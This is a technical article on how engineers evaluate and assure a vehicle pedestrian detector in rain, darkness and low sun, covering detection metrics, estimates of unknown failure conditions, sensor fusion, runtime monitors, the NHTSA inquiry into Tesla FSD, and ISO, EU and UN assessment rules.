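AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong detections from correct ones, and it does not depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a threshold accepts 10% of the wrong detections and 60% of the correct ones in any weather. If 33% of 1,000 detections are wrong, it accepts 33 wrong and 402 correct ones, so 7.6% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42% are wrong, it accepts 42 wrong and 348 correct ones, and the share rises to 10.8%, which exceeds a limit of 10% even though the AUROC has not changed.

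The average over frames rose even more, because the wrong detections were spread differently across frames. One wrong detection is 5% of the total in a frame with 20 accepted detections, but 100% in a frame where it is the only one accepted. AUROC does not measure this difference either. It fell for the transfers into far distance, where correct and wrong detections became harder to tell apart.

It is less certain that the rain caused these changes, because the rain and clear sequences also differed in location and traffic. The label "rain" did not distinguish falling rain from a wet road. The results come from only one network architecture, which had completed about half of its planned training on nuScenes. The AUROC values have no confidence intervals, so their small increase in rain may be due to chance.

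### A target that is easy to meet by detecting less

A detector that rejects everything makes no false detections, so Patel and Jung report retention, the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts. Where a transferred threshold passed at the limit of 0.01, retention was at most 29%.

Averaging over frames makes this worse, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as 0% wrong. If fewer than 1 frame in 100 has any accepted detections, the detector meets a limit of 0.01 even when all of them are wrong. Retention also leaves out the cars that the detector never found. On nuScenes, detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars before any thresholding. If a threshold then kept 29% of those matches, the motion planner would receive about one labelled car in nine, although the labels include distant and partly hidden cars.

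If a pedestrian braking system rejects a correct detection, the vehicle can hit someone. A team that reports only false braking in rain could raise the threshold for accepting a detection as a pedestrian until the false-braking rate looked good, and the results would not show the increase in missed pedestrians. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects, with its own test in every condition. The zero-failure bound applies to that target too.

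### Conditions nobody has listed

These sample sizes apply to conditions that somebody has already identified. Putze and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability of harm by adding up the contributions of all known triggering conditions:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T),

where T is a triggering condition, B the hazardous behaviour and E the hazardous event that follows. They state the assumption behind it, which is that harm arises only from combinations on the list. A condition that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is.

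Clause 11 of ISO 21448 deals with these unknown hazardous scenarios. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, report that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk, and that the criterion is whether the likelihood of meeting such a scenario is "sufficiently small". The standard has no metric for the size of the hazardous set. Even the number of unknown scenarios would not be enough to evaluate the risk, because the areas of the standard's scenario diagram represent numbers of scenarios and not their risk (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies and found that deciding whether test evidence is comprehensive enough remains an important gap.

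**Random driving** gives the most direct evidence because it includes unknown conditions at their natural frequency. If the detector finds 2,995 independent pedestrians on ordinary drives without a miss, the result covers low sun, steam from a manhole and everything else that happens on such drives. The result applies to customers only if they drive in the same places, seasons and weather as the testers.

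But random driving is a poor way to identify the conditions. Suppose there are 100 unknown conditions, each present in 1 of 100,000 encounters, and the detector always misses the pedestrian in them. Together they cause a miss rate of 0.001, the most that the example car's target allows. After 10,000 encounters, about 90 of the 100 would still be unknown. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the rare conditions may be economically infeasible when the tail is this heavy. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, add that in an open environment developers can never be certain that their model of the world includes everything relevant.

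**Targeted search** finds failures much faster. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) describes a simulator search that found 12 to 14 distinct types of collision per run, compared with 11 for an earlier method. Each type gives engineers a specific problem to work on. The count does not measure how often these collisions would happen on the road, because the search deliberately looks for situations that cause them. A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, since it can only vary what the simulator contains.

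Developers can correct for deliberate selection by weighting the results if they know how they selected. Suppose they arrange their drives so that half of all encounters happen in low sun, instead of the usual 3%. Each miss in low sun then counts 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 times, and every other miss counts 0.97/0.5 = 1.94 times. This technique is called importance sampling, and it also covers unknown conditions if the drives are otherwise random. If all the low-sun drives take place in one city, that city's streets and the clothing people wear there distort the result. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case of anyone using importance sampling to reduce real test driving.

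### Estimating what is still missing

The rate at which testers find new conditions contains information about the ones they have not found. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of their estimator that counts only the items of interest. For the example car, these are conditions that have caused a miss:

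probability that the next encounter is a miss from a new condition ≈ U/n,

where n is the number of encounters and U the number of conditions that have caused exactly one miss. If the developers attribute the misses in 100,000 encounters to 25 conditions, nine of which appear only once, the estimate is 9/100,000, or 9% of the tolerable miss rate of 0.001.

The estimator can work even when most conditions remain unknown. With the 100 rare conditions above, about nine would appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters. The estimate would be about 0.0009, which matches the true combined probability of the 90 or so conditions still missing. The developers would know that their list was badly incomplete, but they would still have to identify the missing conditions.

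*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator of the missing probability is reliable in relative terms for every distribution, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a single unknown condition causes a miss in 1 of 20,000 encounters. After 10,000 encounters, it has probably not appeared, and the estimate is zero. If it has appeared once, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, twice the true value. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the Good-Turing estimator does become reliable if the frequencies of rare types decline in a particular regular way. Nobody seems to have shown that the frequencies of conditions that make a pedestrian detector fail decline in this way.

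For the example car, defining a "new condition" may be a bigger problem than the mathematics. If engineers treat every miss as unique, U equals the number of misses and the estimated risk equals the whole miss rate. If they group every miss under "bad visibility", U soon drops to zero, and so does the estimated risk. They therefore have to decide how finely to divide the conditions, preferably by physical cause, before they start sorting the misses.

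The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent and come from the same distribution. One foggy morning can produce five misses from the same new condition, so that condition no longer counts as seen once. Testers also usually change their plans when they find something, which changes the distribution. *STADS* (2018), which applies these estimators to automated software testing, found a large bias early in a test campaign when the search adapted to discoveries, although the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. A search that repeatedly tests low sun will find fewer new conditions because it covers a narrower range. Developers should therefore calculate U/n only from drives whose routes and times they chose in advance, and use discoveries from targeted search to extend the list of known conditions.

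## What to do where perception is not good enough

The example car's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in low sun, above the 0.3% limit its developers set for any single condition. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 deals with such results under headings for modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse, in that order. Modifying the system can mean improving the camera or the network, or adding a different sensor.

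| Option | Helps most with | Helps little with | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better camera, washer or heater | Low sun, night, dirt, ice | Dense fog | Image artefacts, washer fluid on the lens |
| Retraining | Conditions in which the image still shows the pedestrian | Saturated or fogged-out images | Worse detection in conditions that used to work |
| Adding radar | Low sun, darkness, fog | Downpours, slush on both sensors | Conflicting reports, more false braking |
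| Restricting the function | Conditions that the car can recognise | Sudden or unrecognised conditions | No function when someone needs it |
| Handing over to the driver | Slow changes, such as dusk | Sudden changes, glare that also dazzles the driver | A driver who responds too late |

### Improving the camera or the network

Improving a camera can introduce new triggering conditions, so the developers have to analyse the improved camera for them. A camera with a higher dynamic range can record a bright sky and a dark coat in the same image. However, many such cameras combine a short and a long exposure, and a pedestrian who moves between the two can appear with a double or smeared outline. A washer removes dirt, but its fluid briefly blurs the image and can freeze.

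Retraining can worsen performance in other conditions, as it did for one of Gurbindo and colleagues' detectors. Suppose retraining reduces the example car's miss rate in low sun from 0.01 to 0.003, which prevents 210 misses per million encounters. If it also raises the miss rate on clear days from 0.0003 to 0.0007, it adds 280. The car now meets the low-sun limit, but its total rises from 975 to 1,045 misses per million encounters, which exceeds the target of 1,000.

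On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its camera-based driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed a preliminary investigation of FSD, mentions the claim but gives no test results. Such a method could plausibly help if ordinary image processing discards contrast that the sensor has recorded, but it cannot recover contrast from saturated pixels. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for a technical description and the test results.

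### Adding a different sensor

Radar is an obvious addition for low sun because sunlight hardly affects it. Suppose a radar misses 5% of pedestrians in low sun, independently of the camera (an illustrative figure). If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, the miss rate falls to

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

If the car brakes only when both report one, it rises to

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.06,

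which is six times as high as with the camera alone. Braking on either report has a cost too, because the car then also brakes for the false objects of both sensors. A common compromise is to accept a weaker camera detection when the radar reports something in the same place. ISO includes the heuristics used for fusion among the things that can make a fault-free function behave hazardously. One example is Xing and colleagues' road sweeper, which treated a person detected only by its lidar as a stationary obstacle.

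The calculation for low sun assumes independent misses, which is much less plausible for rain. Suppose 5% of the encounters in rain happen in a downpour, with these illustrative miss rates:

| | Camera | Radar | Both, within the same weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rain (95%) | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.000015 |
| Downpour (5%) | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.012 |
| All rain | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |

Multiplying the sensors' average miss rates for all rain would give a joint miss rate of 0.0001. The true rate is six times as high because the downpour makes both sensors worse at the same time, even though they fail independently within each kind of rain. Radar is still worth having, since it reduces misses in rain by about 70%.

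Other causes can affect both sensors at once. Slush can cover the whole front of the car, and a bump in a car park can move both mounts. A child in a dark coat reflects little light and little radar energy. The developers can mount the sensors far apart and give each its own cleaning and power supply, but they still have to measure how often both miss the same pedestrian, which separate tests of the camera and the radar cannot show. To support a limit of 0.001 on the joint miss rate in rain at 95% confidence, they need 2,995 independent encounters recorded with both sensors, without a joint miss.

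Tesla, by contrast, began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it developed software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

### Restricting the function

If developers cannot improve perception enough, they can remove the condition from the operational design domain. Mercedes did this with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes as authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada. The permit that California's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in June 2023 limited the system to daylight and speeds up to 40 mph, and excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any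 weather found to affect the system's performance. The announcement gave no numerical threshold for "heavy", which a car needs to determine when to switch the function off.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, give numerical weather limits for an automated parking system. They classify rain as heavy from 7.7 mm/h, and the densest of their five fog classes covers visibility below 60 metres. They then refine these limits with decision trees, which learn simple if-then rules from simulation results.

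Some of the learned rules look wrong. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as in the paper's list of limits, one rule keeps the car inside its domain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, while its counterpart puts the car outside the domain when visibility is better and all other conditions are the same. The tree may have picked up a coincidence in a small set of simulated drives. Developers should check every learned limit against the physics before building it into a car.

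### Recognising bad conditions while driving

A restriction works only if the car can tell that the condition is present. Several kinds of monitor can help.

**Rain and light sensors** measure the surroundings directly. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much reflects back, which falls when drops sit on the glass. It detects water on only one patch of the windscreen and cannot distinguish rain from a lorry's spray on a dry day. A light sensor measures brightness, which alone is a poor sign of low sun. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's "sunlight" class begins at about 108 lux, which a dull afternoon easily exceeds, and they list the sun's height and direction as separate conditions. A car can calculate both as it drives, then use the light sensor or the number of saturated pixels to check whether clouds or buildings block the sun. This would still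 miss sunlight reflected off a glass building.

**Blockage detection** looks for signs of dirt, water or ice on the sensor. In a moving car, most of the camera image should change from frame to frame, so a patch that stays blurred or unchanged may be blocked. A featureless wall or an empty night road can also produce such a patch. A thin film of dust is hard to recognise until sunlight hits it.

Uncertainty estimates, such as disagreement among the networks in an ensemble, help flag doubtful detections but give no warning when all the networks miss a pedestrian.

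**Detection of unfamiliar inputs** compares an image with the training data. One common method describes each image by a list of numbers z from inside the network and calculates the squared distance

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of these numbers over the training images and Σ describes how they vary together. A large distance means that the image is unusual. But an unusual image can be easy, and a familiar one can be hopeless. If the developers add thousands of overexposed low-sun images to the training data, low sun will no longer look unfamiliar, although the pedestrian may still be invisible.

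Each signal misses some problems, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network to combine measured weather and light with uncertainty about the model and its data. The network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car can then react to a combination such as moderate rain at dusk, even if neither condition crosses its own limit.

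### How reliable is a monitor?

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, measured detection and false-alarm rates for a monitor of a camera-based pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The monitor checks the detector's output against a rule. A pedestrian within 30 metres must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang write their rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how values have to develop over time. A simpler rule reads

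G((distance < 30 m ∧ pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1 s](confidence > 0.8)).

G means "at all times" and F means "at some point in this interval". The rule therefore requires the confidence to exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres. Software generates the monitor from the rule, and the monitor used in the tests needed less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

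In 100 runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the 90% rule 31 times without giving a warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, from which Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% for the false alarm rate. Those runs had clear visibility, so they do not show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in rain that the detector can handle.

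Not all of the 29 failures were missed pedestrians. In one run, the detector's confidence dropped for three frames while a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, but it never lost the pedestrian completely. In another, the car turned a corner into low sun, which saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor flagged the miss because it was already tracking that pedestrian. In the example car's collision, the detector did not report the pedestrian until they were 9 metres away, so this kind of monitor would have had no earlier track to reveal the miss.

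In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had misclassified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the detector must never report a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, which supplies the true identity of every object, but a car on the road would need another sensor to check it.

### The cost of excluding low sun

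The exclusion of low sun improves the example car's miss rate. Of its 975 misses per million encounters, 675 happen in other conditions. With a perfect monitor, the miss rate per remaining encounter is

675 / 970,000 ≈ 0.00070.

If the monitor recognises only 90% of low-sun encounters, 3,000 per million stay in, with 30 misses among them:

(675 + 30) / (970,000 + 3,000) ≈ 0.00072.

The difference is small because the calculation assumes that the unrecognised encounters are no harder than the others. If they are mostly reflections, in which the detector misses 5% of pedestrians, the miss rate is about 0.00085.

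The table adds availability, the share of encounters in which automatic braking is switched on. The last row uses Yang and Wang's upper limit of 3.6% as an illustrative false-alarm rate. The last column includes every pedestrian for whom the car does not brake in time, either because the detector misses them or because automatic braking is off.

| Brake in low sun | Availability | Miss rate while on | Pedestrians without timely braking, per million encounters |
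|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100% | 0.00098 | 975 |
| Off, perfect monitor | 97% | 0.00070 | 30,675 |
| Off, 90% recognised | 97.3% | 0.00072 | 27,705 |
| Off, 90% recognised, 3.6% false alarms | 93.8% | 0.00073 | about 62,600 |

Excluding low sun reduces the miss rate by 29% but leaves about 31 times as many pedestrians without timely braking. The detector is weak in low sun but still finds 99% of pedestrians in time, and switching it off means the system brakes for none of them. The better monitor does more harm here because it switches the brake off more often. If drivers dazzled by low sun fail to brake three times as often, the exclusion affects about 8.5% of the encounters in which only the automatic brake can help.

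Switching off an emergency brake is therefore usually the wrong restriction. The developers can leave it on and restrict what they claim for it. With the cautious planning values for a dry road, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 8.5 metres to stop, so a report at 9 metres is just early enough. The developers could claim that the brake avoids a collision in low sun only at speeds up to 30 km/h. A late report still helps at 50 km/h. In the opening example, the car hit the pedestrian at 37 km/h, with 55% of its original kinetic energy. Switching the brake off in low sun becomes more reasonable if low sun also causes frequent false braking.

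When an automated driving system switches off, by contrast, a human takes over the whole task, so the developers have to ask whether that person drives more safely in low sun than the system does. Either way, they need a minimum availability alongside the limit on misses, because otherwise they could meet any limit by excluding every difficult condition.

False alarms also affect how drivers react to warnings. In the last row, the monitor raises 27,000 correct alarms and about 35,000 false ones per million encounters, so more than half the dashboard warnings would be wrong, even though the monitor is right in over 96% of encounters in other conditions.

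### Handing over to the driver

During a handover, the car must recognise the condition, warn the driver and wait for them to take control. If this takes 6 seconds (an illustrative figure), a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. That may be acceptable when dusk falls slowly, but it is far too long when the car turns a corner into the sun. An automated car could calculate the sun's position along its route and ask the driver to take over before the corner, although it could not predict a cloud of dust in the same way.

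The driver may also have no better view than the camera, or may not be paying attention. ISO gives inattention during Level 2 assistance, which the driver must constantly supervise, as an example of why users need to understand a function's limits. Another example is mode confusion, when a driver believes a function is on when it is off. The example car's driver is always driving, so its system has no control to hand over. It can only warn that the brake may be less effective in low sun, which helps if the driver slows down.

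### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

NHTSA is investigating FSD, a Level 2 system that may not have warned its drivers in time. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The record that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It lists a further six recent incidents that may be related.

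In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began to update its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions.

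The NHTSA letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests that could serve as a checklist for any degradation monitor. The agency asks for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms, the time between the view first becoming obscured and the alert, and the maximum detection distance in fog, smoke and glare. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asks whether changes meant to reduce false braking led to more missed detections, a trade-off the example car's developers also face.

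As part of its investigation, NHTSA also asks Tesla whether public statements about FSD are accurate. One is Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has little reason to expect a handover in fog.

The public still has no detection or false-alarm rates for Tesla's monitor. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) let Tesla postpone eight answers until 23 September, including those on driver alerts, false braking and the details of each crash. The answer on detection counts was still due on 12 August. Land Line reported after the March upgrade that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In October, Digital Trends'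 *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis.

The record so far supports serious concern about late warnings, but it does not show how often they happen. Turning the nine crashes into a rate requires the distance driven in similar conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer may not provide a crash rate for glare or fog. The request also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. The case is therefore more relevant to glare, fog and dust than to an ordinary wet night.

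### Field data and retraining

Developers' work continues after the vehicle is sold. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 has headings for topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. In ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 14 covered field data and retraining, and had a heading for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument.

For the example car, how often each condition occurs is the easiest thing to check. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a year and meet a pedestrian every 10 kilometres. That makes 10 million encounters a year, enough to measure the share in low sun very precisely. If the share is higher than the developers assumed, they have to re-evaluate the system even though the detector has not changed.

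Miss rates are harder to measure because the log records late detections but not complete misses. If the car records the distance at which it first detects each pedestrian, along with the sun angle and wiper state, engineers can look for first detections at less than 19 metres. Some will be of people who stepped out from behind a parked van. The rest are cases like the one at 9 metres, which the car can find even when neither the driver nor the automatic system braked.

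Developers have to design this logging before the vehicle is sold. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Yang and Wang suggest using the failures that a monitor catches to retrain the network and refine the rules. These recordings are valuable, but they include only failures the monitor can recognise. A network retrained on them may get better at tracking pedestrians through glare but learn nothing about those it never detected. Yang and Wang also note that frequent violations can mean a rule is too strict, but a team that relaxes a rule for this reason needs to justify the change using the braking distance.

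A retrained detector needs fresh test data, which for the low-sun limit means another 998 independent encounters without a miss. The monitor needs new tests too, because a threshold that suited the old camera or network may not suit the new one. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether photon-counting led it to adjust its thresholds. Before the new version controls the brake, the developers can run it silently beside the old one in some customers' cars. Both versions process the same images, and engineers can examine every case in which only one of them reported a pedestrian in time.

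## How assessors judge the evidence

After the developers measure how often the detector misses pedestrians in rain, darkness and low sun, somebody else has to judge whether the results are good enough. This assessor can be a colleague from another department, a company the manufacturer hires or a body that acts for the state.

| Who judges | On whose behalf | Against what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
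| Internal SOTIF assessor | The manufacturer | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the manufacturer's acceptance criteria | A recommendation on release |
| Certification body | The manufacturer or supplier that hires it | The standard named in the contract | A certificate |
| Technical service | An approval authority | A regulation | A report to the authority |
| Approval authority | The state | A regulation | Type approval, which the manufacturer needs before selling the car |
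| Consumer test programme | Car buyers | Its own protocol | A rating |

ISO 26262 grades how independent an internal assessor is, from someone other than the person who did the work to someone outside the department that releases the product. A manufacturer can use the same scale for SOTIF. In the United States, no authority approves a car before its sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. A court may also examine the evidence after an accident. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) names liability as a key reason to have a coherent safety argument before release.

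An internal assessor has to ask where the acceptance criterion came from. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists four principles behind such criteria under ISO 21448: the new system should be at least as good as the existing one, its benefits should outweigh its new risks, its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or it should add almost nothing to the lowest natural death rate. An emergency brake that detects only half of all pedestrians is still better than no brake, as long as it rarely brakes by mistake, so almost any weakness in low sun would be acceptable under the first principle. The third principle is stricter because the developers would have to explain why they did not spend a few more winter afternoons recording pedestrians against the sun.

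The same paper warns that some people wrongly assume a component rated QM (quality management) under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, cannot cause SOTIF hazards. The rating means that a fault in the component would not create enough risk to need special safety measures. The Qualcomm engineers rated a hands-off driving function QM because the driver remains responsible, yet their SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could severely injure someone. An assessor should not accept a QM rating for the example car's detector as a reason to skip the weather tests.

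### A process certificate is not a verdict on the detector

EU law has separate procedures for judging a company's processes and judging its product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. Their manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools with which it manages safety over the vehicle's life. An authority grants this certificate after an audit, for at most three years. The manufacturer also needs type approval for the driving system itself, which involves a review of the safety concept and physical tests. (These are the provisions as the Commission adopted them in 2022. It has since amended the regulation.)

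A process certificate does not include a detector's miss rate. One company could develop two detectors under the same certificate, one that misses 0.2% of pedestrians in rain and another that misses 2%. The certificate is still useful because it gives an assessor some reason to believe that the company fixed its tolerances before testing and kept its test drives out of the training data. But when a supplier advertises a detector as "certified to ISO/PAS 8800", a buyer should ask whether the certificate covers the company's processes or a particular version of the detector, and which weather conditions it covers.

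The regulation also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the predecessor of ISO 21448. The regulation's 2022 text predates ISO/PAS 8800, so an assessor could satisfy the original rule without any training in machine learning.

### What the EU asks of automated vehicles

The European Commission uses the term "operational safety" for roughly what ISO calls SOTIF, and it lists missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight among the causes of danger. Its definition of a critical scenario includes low sunlight glaring into cameras. The driving system must recognise rain, snow, fog, light intensity and time of day if its operational design domain depends on them, and it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches the limits of that domain. The manufacturer must also manage wear over the vehicle's lifetime, especially of sensors, and state how precisely each sensor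 must be aligned. These last two rules cover an ageing lens and a bent bracket, whether they are classed as faults or insufficiencies.

One rule specifies when the vehicle must avoid a collision with a road user who enters its lane, including a pedestrian who starts to cross. It must do so if the time to collision at that moment is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the speed, β = 6 m/s² the deceleration, ρ = 0.1 seconds the time to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds the time to reach full braking. At 50 km/h this comes to 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The rule applies only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

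The Commission requires vehicles to meet these values "independently of environmental conditions", which is hard on a wet road. At the 5 m/s² deceleration that the example car's developers assume, a vehicle with the same delays needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would hit a pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead even if its detector worked perfectly. A manufacturer can use other values if it documents them and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. An assessor would then have to judge the manufacturer's argument instead of relying on the formula.

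The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk compared with a manually driven vehicle, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good average is not enough. The requirement is easier to meet in low sun, because low sun dazzles human drivers too.

The Commission suggests an overall criterion of at most one fatality per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a fatality to demonstrate this at 95% confidence. Nobody can drive that much before approval, so assessors have to rely on analysis and on tests of individual scenarios.

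The authority, or a technical service on its behalf, makes spot checks. It examines whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and whether the validation plan covers a reasonable range of scenarios. It also chooses the test parameters, and the tests must cover different environmental conditions within the system's domain. The list of pedestrian tests gives a walking speed of 5 km/h but no rain intensity or light level. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safe. Simulation can support this argument if the manufacturer shows how its results correlate with physical tests, but it cannot replace the required physical tests.

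If the technical service tested the vehicle in dry weather and in rain of 5 mm/h, the manufacturer could use an invariance test on paired images to argue that lighter rain does not cause unexpected behaviour. Nothing in the regulation indicates that the same images could support a claim about rain of 20 mm/h.

### UN rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It requires the system to detect environmental conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to respond, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the required minimum during the vehicle's life.

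The UN's vehicle forum adopted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will enter into force for those that neither object nor opt out. The January draft's benchmark was a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

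The new regulation depends less on fixed tests than earlier ones. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the regulation relies more on the safety management system, the safety case (an assurance argument and its evidence) and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. UN News (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that implement such rules through their own law. Under its draft, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities can require demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt the evidence.

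How assessors should use this freedom is still under discussion. Proposals for an official guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, address three questions that matter for weather:

- An assessor may choose confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and may run them virtually if the simulator is suitable. If a manufacturer excludes sun below 10 degrees, the assessor could try 11 degrees and then 9.
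- Manufacturers can evaluate coverage by environment, driving skills, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, but no single one of these is enough to document it. A full grid of weather conditions would therefore not be sufficient by itself.
- Test laboratories may use ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for competent and traceable measurement, but they do not need accreditation. A rain facility could still supply test results without an outside body having checked its rain gauge.

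According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the drafters expected to submit a revised version in September 2026. The proposal is not a rule, and its wording may change.

### Fixed tests that avoid the sun

The example car only assists a human driver, so the rules for automated driving do not apply to it. It has to pass fixed tests for emergency brakes, which in Europe come from UN Regulation 152. The regulation's performance values for pedestrians apply on a dry road in daylight with no sunlight blinding the sensors. In other conditions the brake may perform worse, but it must not switch off or unreasonably change its strategy, so the developers could not disable it in low sun.

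NHTSA's standard FMVSS 127, as issued in 2024, requires cars to brake for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. Euro NCAP, the European consumer test programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018.

| Test | Darkness | Rain and fog | Low sun ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (2024) | Tested with low and high beams | Excluded | Excluded below 15 degrees and within 25 degrees of the car's direction |
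| Euro NCAP, protocols used until 2025 | Tested | Excluded | Excluded in direct sunlight |

The American exclusion almost matches the example car's definition of low sun (below 10 degrees and within 30 degrees of the viewing direction). The car could pass all of these tests and still hit the pedestrian who has the sun behind them.

The exclusions are sensible because a test that decides whether a car is legal, or how many stars it gets, has to be repeatable. Testers can reproduce darkness easily on an unlit track, whereas low sun and natural rain keep changing during a test. A good rating is therefore evidence about dry nights but almost no evidence about rain or glare. An assessor who wants evidence on those has to find it in the manufacturer's own argument.

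### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers this argument. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the clause has headings for the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the argument. Annex B, which is informative (not binding), contains an example for an AI-based vehicle function, including a roughly 12-page pattern for supervised machine learning. Only these titles are public.

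The annex also has a section on assurance claim points. These are places in an argument where its authors have to justify their confidence, and the headings give one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. For rain, the developers might have to justify the following:

- **Assumption:** customers rarely drive in rain heavier than 15 mm/h.
- **Inference:** if the detector meets its target in rain by day and in rain at night, it meets it in rain.
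- **Evidence:** the rain gauge was right, which matters because a field set to 50 mm/h may deliver only 31.

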